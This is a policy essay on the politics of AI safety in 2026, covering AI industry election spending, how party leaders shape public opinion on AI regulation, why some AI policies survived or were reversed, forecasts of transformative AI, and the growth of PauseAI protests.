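As AI became more prominent, the industry put more money into elections. Leading the Future, the fund that backs candidates who favour the industry's agenda, wants a single national framework for AI. Its committees are super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that one arm supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit can run advertisements without naming its donors. Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that had spent heavily to punish critics and reward allies in both parties. But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign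 finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The best-known success of Leading the Future was the defeat of Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent $15 million for him. Bores lost although his side had nearly twice as much AI money, so the race is poor evidence that the industry can buy a seat. Still, an $8 million campaign against a legislator who wrote an AI law may frighten other legislators.

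Win rates are even less informative. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. But the industry had often funded Republicans, and Democrats did very well that night for many reasons. Spending on a candidate doesn't guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

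### After the noisy vote

Public attention can also produce laws that do little about the danger campaigners had in mind. In the midterms, voters passed data centre restrictions that included a ban on construction in Ohio, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the article's August survey of why Americans opposed data centres, 28 percent of answers mentioned environmental harm, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Ohio's ban addresses the local complaints, but a company can train the same model in another state. Enough bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarce, though nobody designed them to make models safer.

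Public attention also makes opponents organise. Leading the Future started the month after the Senate vote on the moratorium, and its attack on Bores drew AI safety supporters into the midterms. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the fund after many of his employees objected. Each side's campaign gave the other a reason to raise money, and the industry can usually raise more.

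Industry also has the easier task, because it often needs only to prevent a law. In September 2026, when AI was a top news story, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that legislation was not advancing. After the midterms, a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56. The industry was unpopular with voters, but its allies could still block a bill with 41 senators or a presidential veto.

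If Congress passes a law, its effect will depend on wording that few voters will read. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let state laws stand if they are "more protective" than federal law, but by the end of November she had published only an outline. Someone will have to decide whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but weaker audits counts as more protective. Companies will send lawyers to argue the point, and safety groups will need their own. A New Yorker who wants strict rules can easily find out whether Congress passed a law, but she may need a lawyer to tell her whether it overrides the RAISE Act.

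## Do people form their own views on AI or take them from leaders?

On unfamiliar issues, voters often adopt the views of politicians they already like. Most people have thought little about AI policy, so a popular leader might find it easy to turn his supporters against regulation. President Trump provided a test in September 2026 by calling the danger from AI a hoax. In polls a month later, most Republican voters still wanted more regulation, but a much larger share of Democrats did.

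### How people answer a pollster

The best-known account of how leaders shape opinion is the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people receive political messages, more of them if they follow politics closely, and accept or reject each one. Masaryk University's *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people resist arguments that clash with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. When a pollster calls, most people have no settled opinion to report, so they average whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

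Suppose a pollster asks a Republican voter about AI regulation. She remembers a chatbot that harmed a teenager, a neighbour who lost his job, the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning about falling behind China. Three of the four favour regulation, so she will probably support it. If she then hears Trump give two more reasons against it, she has three on each side and could answer either way, though she still believes everything she believed before.

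The model also predicts that the parties' most attentive supporters will be the first to divide along party lines. A Republican who follows the news closely will hear what Trump thinks and know that a warning from Kamala Harris comes from the other party, whereas one who ignores the news won't hear Trump's view.

Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller defended the model but conceded that his book had understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. People may struggle to express some of these opinions to a pollster. A truck driver's fear of losing his job to a machine could be one of them.

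### Choosing the politician first

Voters who agree with a politician may have copied his position, or they may have chosen him because of it. Researchers usually can't tell which from a single poll, so Lenz, in *Follow the Leader?*, used panel data, which track the same people over repeated interviews. If voters choose by position, those who disagree with a candidate should leave him once the issue becomes prominent. Lenz found that they more often kept the candidate and changed their position. In the 2000 US presidential campaign, for example, many voters learned where George W. Bush and Al Gore stood on investing Social Security money in the stock market, and then adopted their own candidate's view.

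Gelineau, in *Do Quebeckers Follow the Leader?*, found support for Lenz's theory in a panel of more than 50,000 people. Republican voters also turned against free trade after Trump campaigned against it in 2016 (*How do voters form their political preferences*, Cambridge University Press, 2023). In field experiments by the political scientists David Broockman and Daniel Butler, legislators wrote to their constituents about policy issues. Voters often adopted the legislator's position even when the letter gave little justification, and they did not think worse of a legislator for holding a view they had opposed (summarised in Kuipers, *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S*).

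If people take their views on AI from party leaders, persuading those leaders also moves the public. Convincing one popular Republican could change more Republican minds than years of leafleting. A mass campaign without allies among party leaders would fade when politicians lost interest, or split along party lines once they took sides.

Lenz's findings also weaken the electoral threat that gives mobilization its force. He found that even on prominent issues, voters rarely switched to the candidate who agreed with them. Many don't know where the candidates stand. In YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, he reports that only about 60 percent of respondents knew that Barack Obama and the Democrats were more pro-choice on abortion than Mitt Romney and the Republicans. But Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on performance, so a president might lose more votes over an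 AI disaster than over opposing AI laws.

### When people know what a policy does

Voters rely less on their party when they know what a policy would do. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reports two experiments comparing the effects of policy details and party endorsements. According to The Journalist's Resource, the first had 2,473 participants, half Republicans and half Democrats. They read an article about a liberal or a conservative policy, and Bullock also varied which party supported it. The policy's content affected attitudes at least as much as the endorsements did.

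Researchers writing for LSE (2019) found that Democrats supported whichever tax their party favored, sales or income, until the researchers told them that sales taxes fall hardest on the poor. Party cues also had less influence on opinions about policies that were obviously liberal or conservative.

A campaign that explains what an audit requirement does might therefore win support that survives a hostile speech. But Bullock points out that people rarely know even a modest amount about policies. He gave his participants an article to read, whereas a campaign has to get voters' attention first. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* finds that when party elites are polarised, endorsements have more effect, information has less, and people become more confident in their opinions. Explanations should therefore work best before the parties divide.

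Voters are also less likely to follow their party's position when they suspect the motive behind it. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people who learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced their party's position followed the party significantly less. Republicans may be open to a similar argument about AI. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 74 percent of them said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

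### How climate change divided the parties

Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. A common explanation is the influence of conservative media and industry-funded sceptics. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues instead that Democratic politicians set off a backlash by taking up the cause. A Breakthrough Institute essay makes the same argument; according to the essay, Republicans mostly heard about climate change from politicians they opposed.

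Merkley and Stecula compared news coverage of climate change with public opinion over time. According to Big Think, Republican scepticism rose after Democratic messages in favour of climate science became more common, while changes in opinion did not predict later changes in the messages. This order fits their argument, but proposals for expensive climate laws could have prompted both the messages and the scepticism. They therefore also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read a statement of the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported their conclusion that such cues make some people more sceptical.

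Leaders don't influence public opinion this much on every scientific question. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Beliefs about evolution probably rest on religion, which people learn long before they hear a politician discuss the subject. Fears about AI may likewise rest on people's concern for their jobs and children, but opinions on licensing or an AI treaty probably have no such independent basis.

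### What happened after Trump called it a hoax

In mid-September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* reports that Vice President Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a Trojan horse". Trump also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and compared it with climate warnings, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Leading Democrats took the other side. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* reports that Obama called for concrete laws, and Harris for a slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement.

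Cue theory predicts that Republican support for regulation should have fallen after this, especially among attentive voters who like Trump, while Democratic support held steady or rose. Earlier polls had found little difference between the parties. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* (January 2025) reported that equal shares of Republicans and Democrats backed safety mandates. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reported slightly more support for government certification of AI among Republicans than among Democrats.

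Two polls on whether safety or innovation should come first are the closest thing to a comparison of opinion before and after Trump's posts. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May, and *Trump and AI* (2026) reports answers from 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the posts. The two October polls below, from CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), were taken after his message had had more time to spread, but their questions were different.

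| Poll | Date | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | January 2025 | Safety mandates and approval before release | 74% | 74% |
| RCR Wireless | July–August 2025 | Government certification of AI | 84% | 81% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Protecting the public before promoting innovation | 77% | 83% |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | Safety before innovation | 73% | 80% |
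| CNA | Early October 2026 | Stricter government regulation | 61% | 80% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October 2026, Georgia only | Government should do more to regulate AI | 61% | 82% |

Between May and September the Republican figure fell by four points and the Democratic one by three. Neither change means much, because each poll included only a few hundred supporters of each party and the September respondents could answer "not sure". In October the gap between the parties was about 20 points. That fits cue theory, but the question's wording may explain much of it, since many Republicans dislike government regulation in general. Long before Trump's posts, Transformer's January 2025 poll found a 15-point gap on a question about a government body, with 63 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans wanting Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute.

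The polls therefore rule out a Republican collapse but not a moderate decline. The effect may have been limited partly because many Republicans had not understood Trump's position. In *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28 percent thought he put safety first, and the rest were unsure. Some may have assumed that a president they liked agreed with them. They also didn't treat him as an authority on AI. While 77 percent approved of his performance as president, only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent were unsure. Those undecided Republicans could still follow him as they learn more about his views.

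Republicans were also hearing conflicting messages from their own side. Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer, the president of Humans First, had already signed a letter asking Trump to order government testing of new models, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*. Two weeks after his posts, Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including work with independent auditors. A Republican could have taken that as a sign that the danger was real.

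The parties differed more over how serious the danger was. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In a later national poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. We can't attribute these gaps to Trump without earlier answers to the same questions. Still, the gaps suggest Republican voters could keep supporting rules on jobs and children while losing interest in laws against catastrophe.

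### Scientists, companies and people who quit

Scientists and former AI company employees can warn the public without representing a political party. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. Sixty-nine percent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Fifty-five percent thought slowing down would be good, and 13 percent thought it would be bad. Trump's posts had clearly not discredited the idea, though these respondents might have favoured a slowdown even without hearing any warnings.

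Expert messengers look less effective over a longer period. In CNA's October poll, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, about the same share as in August 2025. The scientists, company chiefs and departing employees who spoke out in between had not visibly increased it. They may have prevented a fall by offsetting messages like Trump's, but the poll can't show that.

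AI companies are poor messengers because few people trust them. In the Demand Progress poll, 8 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans trusted companies to prioritize safety enough. A company's warning about its own product might seem more believable because it appears to go against the company's interests, but Vance's "Trojan horse" remark gave Republicans a reason to suspect a trick. It is harder to accuse an employee who has resigned of such a trick.

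Climate scientists did not speak for a party either, but their message still lost Republican support once Democratic politicians repeated it. A useful experiment would show randomly chosen groups of Republicans the same AI bill, endorsed by one or more of Trump, Harris, a scientist and a former AI company employee, and ask for their views immediately and again a month later. It would test whether an expert's endorsement still persuades Republicans when a Democratic politician also endorses the bill.

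### How AI could still become a party issue

Neither party was firmly trusted on AI in autumn 2026. About four in ten Americans trusted neither, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a small Republican lead in one September poll, but Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage a week later.

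Competition with China is a likely source of division because it lets a Republican leader oppose a slowdown without denying the danger. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to stay ahead. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the US to act alone. PauseAI's demand for a binding treaty is therefore more likely to divide people by party than a demand for domestic audits.

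Democratic politicians could then become the main public supporters of a pause, and journalists would cover it as a fight between the parties. Republicans who follow politics would learn their party's position, and Republican legislators who supported a pause would risk losing a primary. Campaigners can make this less likely by recruiting Republicans early to speak to Republican voters, as Humans First does. But they can't choose everyone who speaks for a pause, and Harris has already called for a slowdown.

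## Do AI safety policies last if no public stands behind them?

Safety advocates won several policies in 2023 and 2024 with very little help from voters. Transformer counts President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act among them, and judges that these successes "proved fragile". Supporters of mass mobilization say politicians can easily undo such policies because hardly anyone is angry to lose them. This is partly right, but a president can cancel a popular executive order almost as easily as an obscure one, and some policies that voters never noticed have lasted for decades.

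### How policies gain and lose defenders

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effects of a policy on later politics. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes how a policy can create the group that later defends it. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand more. AARP, the American lobby for retired people, attracted members by selling insurance that filled gaps in government health cover. A law that passes without a movement behind it may therefore still gain a movement that supports it later.

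Policies also create opponents. Pierson cited David Vogel's work on the US regulations of the early 1970s. These regulations covered many industries at once, which led companies with little else in common to build joint lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. Pierson warned that nobody yet knew how common any of these effects were.

Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, followed major reforms after they passed. The vulnerable ones take something valuable from a few organised interests to give everyone a small benefit. One example in Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed many corporate loopholes. Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could return to the same committees, and over the years they got new loopholes. Airline deregulation lasted much better. Congress abolished the board that had protected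 airlines from competition, so opponents of deregulation had no agency to go back to.

A law on catastrophic AI risk looks more like the tax reform. A few rich companies pay for it, and everyone else benefits by avoiding a disaster. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that it is hard to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a lot of good. He also gives little weight to opinion polls taken when a law passes, because organised supporters matter more in the long run. If he is right, the large majorities that campaigners cite in favour of AI regulation are weak evidence that such a law would last.

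New programmes are most at risk in their early years. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) studied the federal programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. As Patashnik summarises their results, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of major change or termination in each of its first ten years, and about a 1 percent chance of termination. If each year's risk is independent, between 34 and 40 percent of programmes will change greatly or end within a decade, and about 10 percent will end. Berry and colleagues found that a programme is more likely to be cut or ended when the party make-up of Congress differs from what it was when the programme was created.

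### Biden's order and the president who revoked it

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. Experts had helped to write it, including staff at the think tank RAND, and opponents later used this against it. In a September 2024 letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) complained of RAND's "outsized role" in the drafting and said that the order protected powerful AI companies. RAND said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

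Donald Trump promised during his campaign to repeal the order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), the revocation immediately halted the reporting requirements. Three days later, Trump signed a second order directing agencies to revise or rescind any action under Biden's order that might hold back American AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called Biden's requirements "onerous and unnecessary government control".

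Public support alone would probably not have saved Biden's AI order. In a poll the month Trump revoked it, about three-quarters of Republicans backed safety mandates for AI. Trump also revoked Biden's order on prescription drug prices that day, although cheaper medicine is about as popular as any policy in American politics. He left in place the $35 monthly cap on insulin costs for Medicare patients, which Congress had written into a 2022 law. The two drug policies had similar public support, so their legal form explains much more of the difference in outcome.

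Not all executive orders are so short-lived. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change their predecessors' orders, reports that presidents had revoked 31 percent of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. It also finds that presidents alter fewer orders when they are unpopular or face a hostile Congress. Because the study measures the president's popularity rather than support for the order, it doesn't show that a movement can protect a particular policy. Trump began his term with Republican majorities in both chambers, so he had little to fear from Congress.

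He could not undo some of what the order had already produced. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that agencies had written their reports and anyone could build on them. The US AI Safety Institute also survived. According to the Conference Board, the Biden administration had set it up on the same day as the order but separately from it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it continued testing models. Such continuity is common in Washington. The political scientist David Lewis (2002) notes that when the government "terminates" an agency, it usually moves the agency's functions elsewhere.

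The Conference Board also notes that Trump at first kept another Biden order, which made it easier to build data centres on federal land. He replaced it six months later with an order that served the same purpose. Data centre builders are the kind of organised beneficiary Pierson describes, and the safety order had no such beneficiary. But Trump also wanted more data centres, so the builders may not have needed to lobby him hard.

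### Europe's delayed duties

The AI Act is harder to undo than an executive order. The European Commission has to propose any change, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to it. Safety advocates, some of them working inside regulatory bodies, helped get testing and transparency requirements into the law. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models with self-regulation. Parliament's negotiators resisted, and the Act passed in 2024 with binding duties.

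In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package known as the Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply with the first rules on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Those rules now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

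The delay fits the theory that quiet policies erode. More than forty European chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in the rules. Over a hundred civil society groups and trade unions objected to the Commission's wider plans for loosening digital law, but few voters would have noticed that a start date had moved. Pierson described such tactics in a later book on cuts to pensions and other benefits. According to the Independent Institute's review, governments made cuts less politically damaging by obscuring the losses, spreading them thinly and delaying them. Postponing a protection that nobody has yet received combines all three tactics.

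The same package added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. The ban followed an outcry over the chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised pictures of real women and children. Legislators weakened rules that few people were watching but added one that many had demanded, which is fairly good evidence that public anger affects which rules survive.

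But the delay also happened because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Even a larger movement that made the delay embarrassing could not have written the standards. The Omnibus did not change the start date of the duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These duties, which matter most for catastrophic risk, have applied since August 2025, so the part of the Act that safety advocates cared about most has so far lasted better than the rest.

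### A new name for the British institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Rishi Sunak's turn towards AI risk in 2023, has outlasted his premiership by more than two years, although no movement campaigned for it and no statute protects it. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons rather than on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and continued to test frontier models. By late 2026 it was warning a third prime minister about loss of control of AI.

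Unlike Biden's order, the institute had its own staff and money. Sunak's government gave the taskforce that preceded it £100 million, and Transformer credits the institute with recruiting top technical staff from leading laboratories. Ministers who closed it would have lost expertise they could not easily replace, and they would have looked reckless during a run of AI incidents. The new name also helped tie its work to national security, which governments of both parties want to be seen to protect.

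The institute faced little opposition because companies can decline its tests. If Parliament let it block the release of a model, developers would have a strong reason to lobby to abolish it. Its survival is therefore good evidence that insiders can build a lasting advisory body, but weak evidence that they could protect a powerful regulator.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to develop more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead offered published safety plans and regular risk reports.

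Anthropic's founders already believed in catastrophic risk, but the promise still failed because keeping it could have meant falling behind companies that had made no such promise. That is the worst result for a player in Grace's game. Few customers had probably heard of the promise, so a boycott was unlikely. The law didn't prevent the change either, since California's SB 53 only requires a company that changes its safety framework to publish the new version and explain why.

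Public pressure might have made it harder for Anthropic to drop its promise, but that pressure would have fallen on Anthropic alone, since its less careful rivals had made no such promise. A law binding every developer would have removed Anthropic's reason for backing out.

### Insiders who lasted and a movement that lost

The Nunn-Lugar programme shows that a policy can survive without public support. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, congressional leaders dropped a plan to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid because voters in a recession disliked sending money abroad. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, and Richard Lugar, a Republican one, then brought colleagues together to hear experts explain how Soviet nuclear weapons could fall into the wrong hands. Within days the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the Pentagon spend $400 million on securing and destroying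 the weapons.

The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. It continued under presidents of both parties, and most of its work in Russia ended only when the Russian government stopped cooperating in the 2010s. It had a statute, a yearly share of the defence budget, Pentagon staff, and American contractors who earned money from the work. Lugar also kept defending it in the Senate until he left in 2013. But the programme took nothing away from an American industry, so it is a better guide to the prospects of a testing institute than to those of binding limits on AI companies.

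Prohibition had the organised public support and secure legal form that Nunn-Lugar lacked. The Anti-Saloon League organised churchgoers to vote for whichever candidate would ban alcohol, regardless of party, and succeeded in getting the ban into the US Constitution, the most secure legal form available. The ban still lasted only from January 1920 until its repeal in December 1933. Governments had never paid for enough enforcement, and drinkers resented the law. A women's organisation for repeal claimed over a million members. The Depression then made the loss of jobs and alcohol tax revenue much harder to defend.

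Prohibition interfered with something millions of people did every week. Rules on audits and incident reports would not, but a long pause could be more like Prohibition if it delayed products people expected or if people blamed it for a weak economy. A movement that won a pause would have to keep its supporters for as long as the pause lasted.

Neither case is typical, and other movements have won laws that endured. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 a few months after some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day. The Act's benefits are as widely spread as those of AI safety, but Patashnik and Zelizer name it among the reforms that became self-reinforcing. It let citizens sue polluters and sue the government for failing to enforce it, so environmental groups could defend it in court long after the mass mobilization ended.

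### What each strategy can supply

| Policy | Legal form | Money and staff | Main defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | Existing agencies | Safety experts and some officials | Revoked in under 15 months |
| EU AI Act | EU law | Regulators in Brussels and national capitals | Parliament's negotiators, civil society groups | In force, with high-risk duties delayed |
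| UK institute | No statute | Its own budget and specialists | Ministers and officials who use its work | Renamed, narrower and still testing |
| Anthropic's pledge | Company policy | The company's own staff | Safety advocates inside and outside the company | Dropped after about 29 months |
| Nunn-Lugar | Statute | Defence budget, Pentagon staff | Senators from both parties, contractors | Over 20 years in Russia |
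| Prohibition | Constitutional amendment | Too little enforcement | Temperance movement | Repealed after almost 14 years |

We can't measure how much each feature matters from six hand-picked cases, but they suggest that a policy should need more than one person's signature to cancel it and should have its own budget and staff. Elite persuasion is well suited to arranging both, because someone has to draft the clause that creates an agency and persuade a committee to fund it, and few constituents will ever ask for that. Insiders can also recruit sponsors from both parties, which helps because Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported, according to a study by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead that Patashnik described to the Niskanen Center.

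Insiders, however, often settle for an executive order or a voluntary pledge because they lack the votes for a statute. In 2026 an American AI law that the president opposed would need two-thirds of both chambers. Briefings alone seem unlikely to win that many votes against a rich industry, so mass mobilization may be necessary to get a statute, which is the safer legal form. It can also make legislators afraid to weaken the law later, if someone tells voters when a delay or an amendment is coming.

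Neither strategy easily creates organised beneficiaries, because people can't identify a catastrophe that a law prevented. Careful drafting might create some. If the FRONTIER Act's independent audits became law, auditors would have a financial reason to defend them, and companies that had already paid to comply might want new rivals to pay too. But auditors might care more about their fees than the quality of the audits, and could later resist a better system. Parents' groups and unions would be harder to buy off, though they would probably fight first for the parts of a law that protect children and jobs.

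A movement also has to still exist when politicians reopen the law, and the period when a programme is most at risk lasts about ten years. In 2026, three years after it began, PauseAI warned that it had only a few months' money left.

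## Is there enough time to build a mass movement?

Critics of mass mobilization often object that it takes too long. British campaigners founded the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade twenty years later. Transformer notes that this would be too slow for anyone who expects human-level AI soon. How much the objection matters depends on when powerful AI arrives, which nobody knows, and on how long movements take to win, which has ranged from about a year to most of a century.

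### When could transformative AI arrive?

Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters replace this vague idea with definitions that are easier to check, and their predicted dates differ partly because they use different definitions.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives one of the earlier dates for "top-expert-dominating AI", a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A commenter under Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) gives the group's date as February 2029. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four to four and a half months. A date as early as 2029 is plausible only if progress stays very fast.

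The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives one of the later forecasts for AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on forecasting questions) in 2047. Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the median expert's overall probability of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 percent. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

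Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were in between. In July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system, which has to pass harder tests, in October 2032.

Campaigners have less time than these dates suggest, because a law has to take effect before it can restrain anyone. The EU's rules on high-risk uses will start more than three years after the AI Act passed. If top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029 and a law needs a year to take effect, campaigners have about fourteen months from the end of 2026 to pass one.

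### How long other movements took

| Campaign | Start | First major national law | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US women's suffrage | 1848, Seneca Falls convention | 1920, constitutional amendment | 72 years |
| British abolition | 1787, founding of the committee | 1807, ban on the slave trade | 20 years |
| Mothers Against Drunk Driving | 1980 | 1984, national drinking age law | 4 years |
| The Big Ask | 2005 | 2008, Climate Change Act | 3.5 years |
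| Earth Day | September 1969, call for a national protest | December 1970, Clean Air Act | 15 months |

The British public turned against the slave trade much faster than Parliament did. By 1792 campaigners had gathered about 390,000 signatures on more than 500 petitions, and the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. Then the Lords stalled, war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous, and popular campaigning faded. Insiders did much of the later work. In 1806 they won a ban on supplying enslaved people to foreign colonies by presenting it as a war measure, which made it easier to pass a full ban on the trade a year later. Parliament did not vote to end slavery itself in most of the empire until 1833, and many freed people had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

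Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly, which he finds hopeful. The first five years of their campaign support his claim, but the next fifteen show that a campaign can win over the public and still wait a long time for a law.

The American environmental movement was faster partly because it had a head start. Conservation groups had existed for decades, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had alarmed readers in 1962, and Congress had passed a weaker Clean Air Act in 1963. Voters could see and smell the pollution. President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival in the next election, competed to look tougher on it. Industry had not yet built the joint lobbies it later formed in response to these laws, whereas AI companies and their investors already have one, Leading the Future.

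Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. Four years later, Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Bereaved parents were very hard to argue with, the measure cost the government little, and the 18- to 20-year-olds who lost most from it had little political power. The Big Ask faced a powerful industry, but Labour and the Conservatives were competing for environmentally minded voters.

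All five campaigns won, and including the many that never got a law would make movements look slower still. But the fast cases suggest a campaign moves quickest when the harm is visible, the opposition is weak or unprepared, and rival politicians want the credit. A law on audits or incident reporting might have some of these advantages, but a pause would have fewer because it would cost a rich industry far more. PauseAI turned three in 2026, so it is nearly as old as The Big Ask was when Parliament passed the law it campaigned for.

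### How fast are the protests growing?

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023. In the summer of 2025, a few dozen attended a protest outside Google DeepMind in London. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of several AI companies, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

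If the summer protest drew 40 people, turnout grew 7.5 times in eight months, doubling every 2.75 months. Growing from 300 people to a million takes 11.7 more doublings. At the same rate, a London march would reach a million people about 32 months after the February protest, in November 2028. If turnout doubled every six months instead, reaching a million would take about 70 months.

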